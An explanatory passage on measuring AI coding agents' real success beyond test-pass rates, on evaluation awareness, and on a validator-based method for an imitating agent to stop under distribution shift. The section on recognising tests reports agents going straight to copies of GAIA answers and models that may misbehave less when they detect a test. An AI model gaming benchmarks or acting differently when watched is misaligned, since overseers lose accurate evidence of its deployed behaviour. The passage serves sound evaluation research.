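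A stricter standard can also shorten an estimated time horizon. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet based on the automated grader and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR considers these estimates less stable than its main result.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that project authors often write tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example in which many valid patches fail because the tests import a function by a specific name that a correct solution doesn't need to use. METR, however, found valid patches rejected on only one of the 27 issues it checked.

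If a share s of an agent's patches pass the tests, users accept a share m of those, and a share f of the failed patches is actually acceptable, then

success for users = s × m + (1 − s) × f

The test measures only how often an agent's patches pass. Suppose agent A passes 70% of the tests and users accept 40% of its passing patches, while agent B passes 60% and users accept 60% of those. If users accept no failing patches, A succeeds for users 28% of the time and B 36%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. METR's results suggest that the acceptance rate for passing patches can differ between models, because GPT-5's patches had clearly worse code quality than those of Anthropic's models. A developer can estimate how often users accept passing and failing patches by asking them to review a random sample of both from each agent.

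### When a model recognises the test

The limit also assumes that the agent follows the same policy in both environments. That assumption fails in practice if a language model detects from a cue that it is being tested and behaves differently.

A benchmark can accidentally reveal to agents that they are being tested. Princeton researchers found that the file paths of GAIA's attachments did this by including the benchmark's name. In many runs, agents also went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The researchers removed the name from the paths and blocked access to common copies. A score from the earlier setup could have included successes that would be impossible on a new question from a user.

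In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured recognition more directly by asking models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and a model that recognises a test when asked may not act on that recognition.

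A model that recognises tests may misbehave less often in them than in deployment. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of deployed runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test runs, and the others resemble deployment, the action will appear in only 1% of test runs. More test runs would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

Developers sometimes count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. This count can miss many cases, because a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it. A better check is to run the same tasks with and without a suspected cue. The difference in results measures the effect of that cue, but other cues may still affect the model.

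### Stopping when the recordings offer no guidance

If a developer can't tell how much the environment has changed, the agent can stop when its training no longer determines what to do. Goel and colleagues study this for agents that copy an expert. The developer has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but recordings of the same expert in the new environment show only the states. For example, dashcam videos from another city show where drivers went but not how they steered.

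For a deterministic expert that the policy class contains, their method works as follows.

1. The developer finds all policies in the class that match the expert on every labelled step.
2. One of them becomes the agent's policy.
3. With the help of the unlabelled runs, the method picks a small set of the others as *validators*.
4. The agent acts for as long as every validator would choose the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

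If the recordings show only dry roads, two policies may match the expert on every recording but differ on ice. If one drives and the other is a validator, the car stops at the first icy state where they would act differently, so the method doesn't have to determine which policy is right.

A few validators are enough because policies drawn at random from the same distribution are equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent. If one of 20 such policies is the competitor and the other 19 are validators, the competitor disagrees before any validator does on at most one run in 20. Goel and colleagues use game theory to derive from this a way of choosing validators at random that works against every competitor. The expert's own policy is one of the possible competitors, so the agent rarely departs from the expert before a validator stops it.

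Let m be the number of labelled runs, n the number of unlabelled runs and η a tolerance that the developer chooses. With 95% confidence, and ignoring a small error from the computation,

share of runs stopped in the training environment ≤ 2Z/m

extra cost before stopping in the new environment ≤ C_max × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

where C_max is the most that a run can cost, and Z is (7 × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) × ln|Π| + ln 100, with ⌈2/η⌉ rounded up to a whole number. The horizon has no effect except through C_max and the size of the policy class.

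These limits require a lot of data. For a million policies and η = 10%, Z is about 1,950. About 39,000 labelled runs keep the stopping rate in the training environment below 10%, and 390,000 unlabelled runs keep the extra cost below 15% of C_max. By comparison, 1,700 recorded runs were enough to limit disagreement to 1% of runs when the environment stayed the same. These are worst-case limits, so an agent may need far less data in practice.

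An agent that stops at once always satisfies the guarantee on extra cost, which doesn't limit how many runs the agent leaves unfinished in the new environment. Goel and colleagues therefore give a separate limit on unfinished runs. It includes the total variation between the expert's runs in the two environments, which is at most Tδ + δ₀ by the argument at the start of this section. With T = 100, δ = 0.1%, the same starting tasks and the amounts of data above, the agent leaves at most about 30% of runs unfinished. If the expert's runs in the two environments have nothing in common, the agent may stop every time.

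When the shift is this small, an agent that never stops could be the better choice, since its failure rate on a pass-or-fail task would rise by at most 10 points. Stopping is more valuable when the shift is large or unknown.

The extra cost in this guarantee covers only the steps before the agent stops, so a car that halts in the middle of a motorway could satisfy it. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and finishes the run, so the cost includes any bad situation the agent leaves behind. They prove this result for agents and experts that may choose actions at random. The agent keeps a running total of how far its action probabilities differ from each validator's, and hands over when any total passes a threshold. For such agents, halving both the tolerated extra cost and the stopping rate can require at least eight times as many labelled examples.

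The guarantees weaken if no available policy matches the expert exactly. Suppose the best policy departs from the expert in 1% of runs in each environment. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limits on the stopping rate in training and on the relative extra cost level off at around 10%, the square root of 1%. The same analysis covers a different expert in the new environment, provided at least one available policy agrees closely with both experts. The car with worn brakes fails this condition for the same reason that λ was large.

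Goel and colleagues tried a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. The expert's training runs had no wind, while the new environment had wind from one side and a stronger push at the start. They ran 20 trials, each with 30 labelled runs, 30 unlabelled runs and three validators. As they raised the threshold, handovers soon became rare in the training environment but fell much more slowly in the wind. With a suitable threshold, the agent could detect the change without interrupting many ordinary runs. But a higher threshold also let it fly longer in the wind before handing over, and its performance moved towards that of an agent that never stopped.
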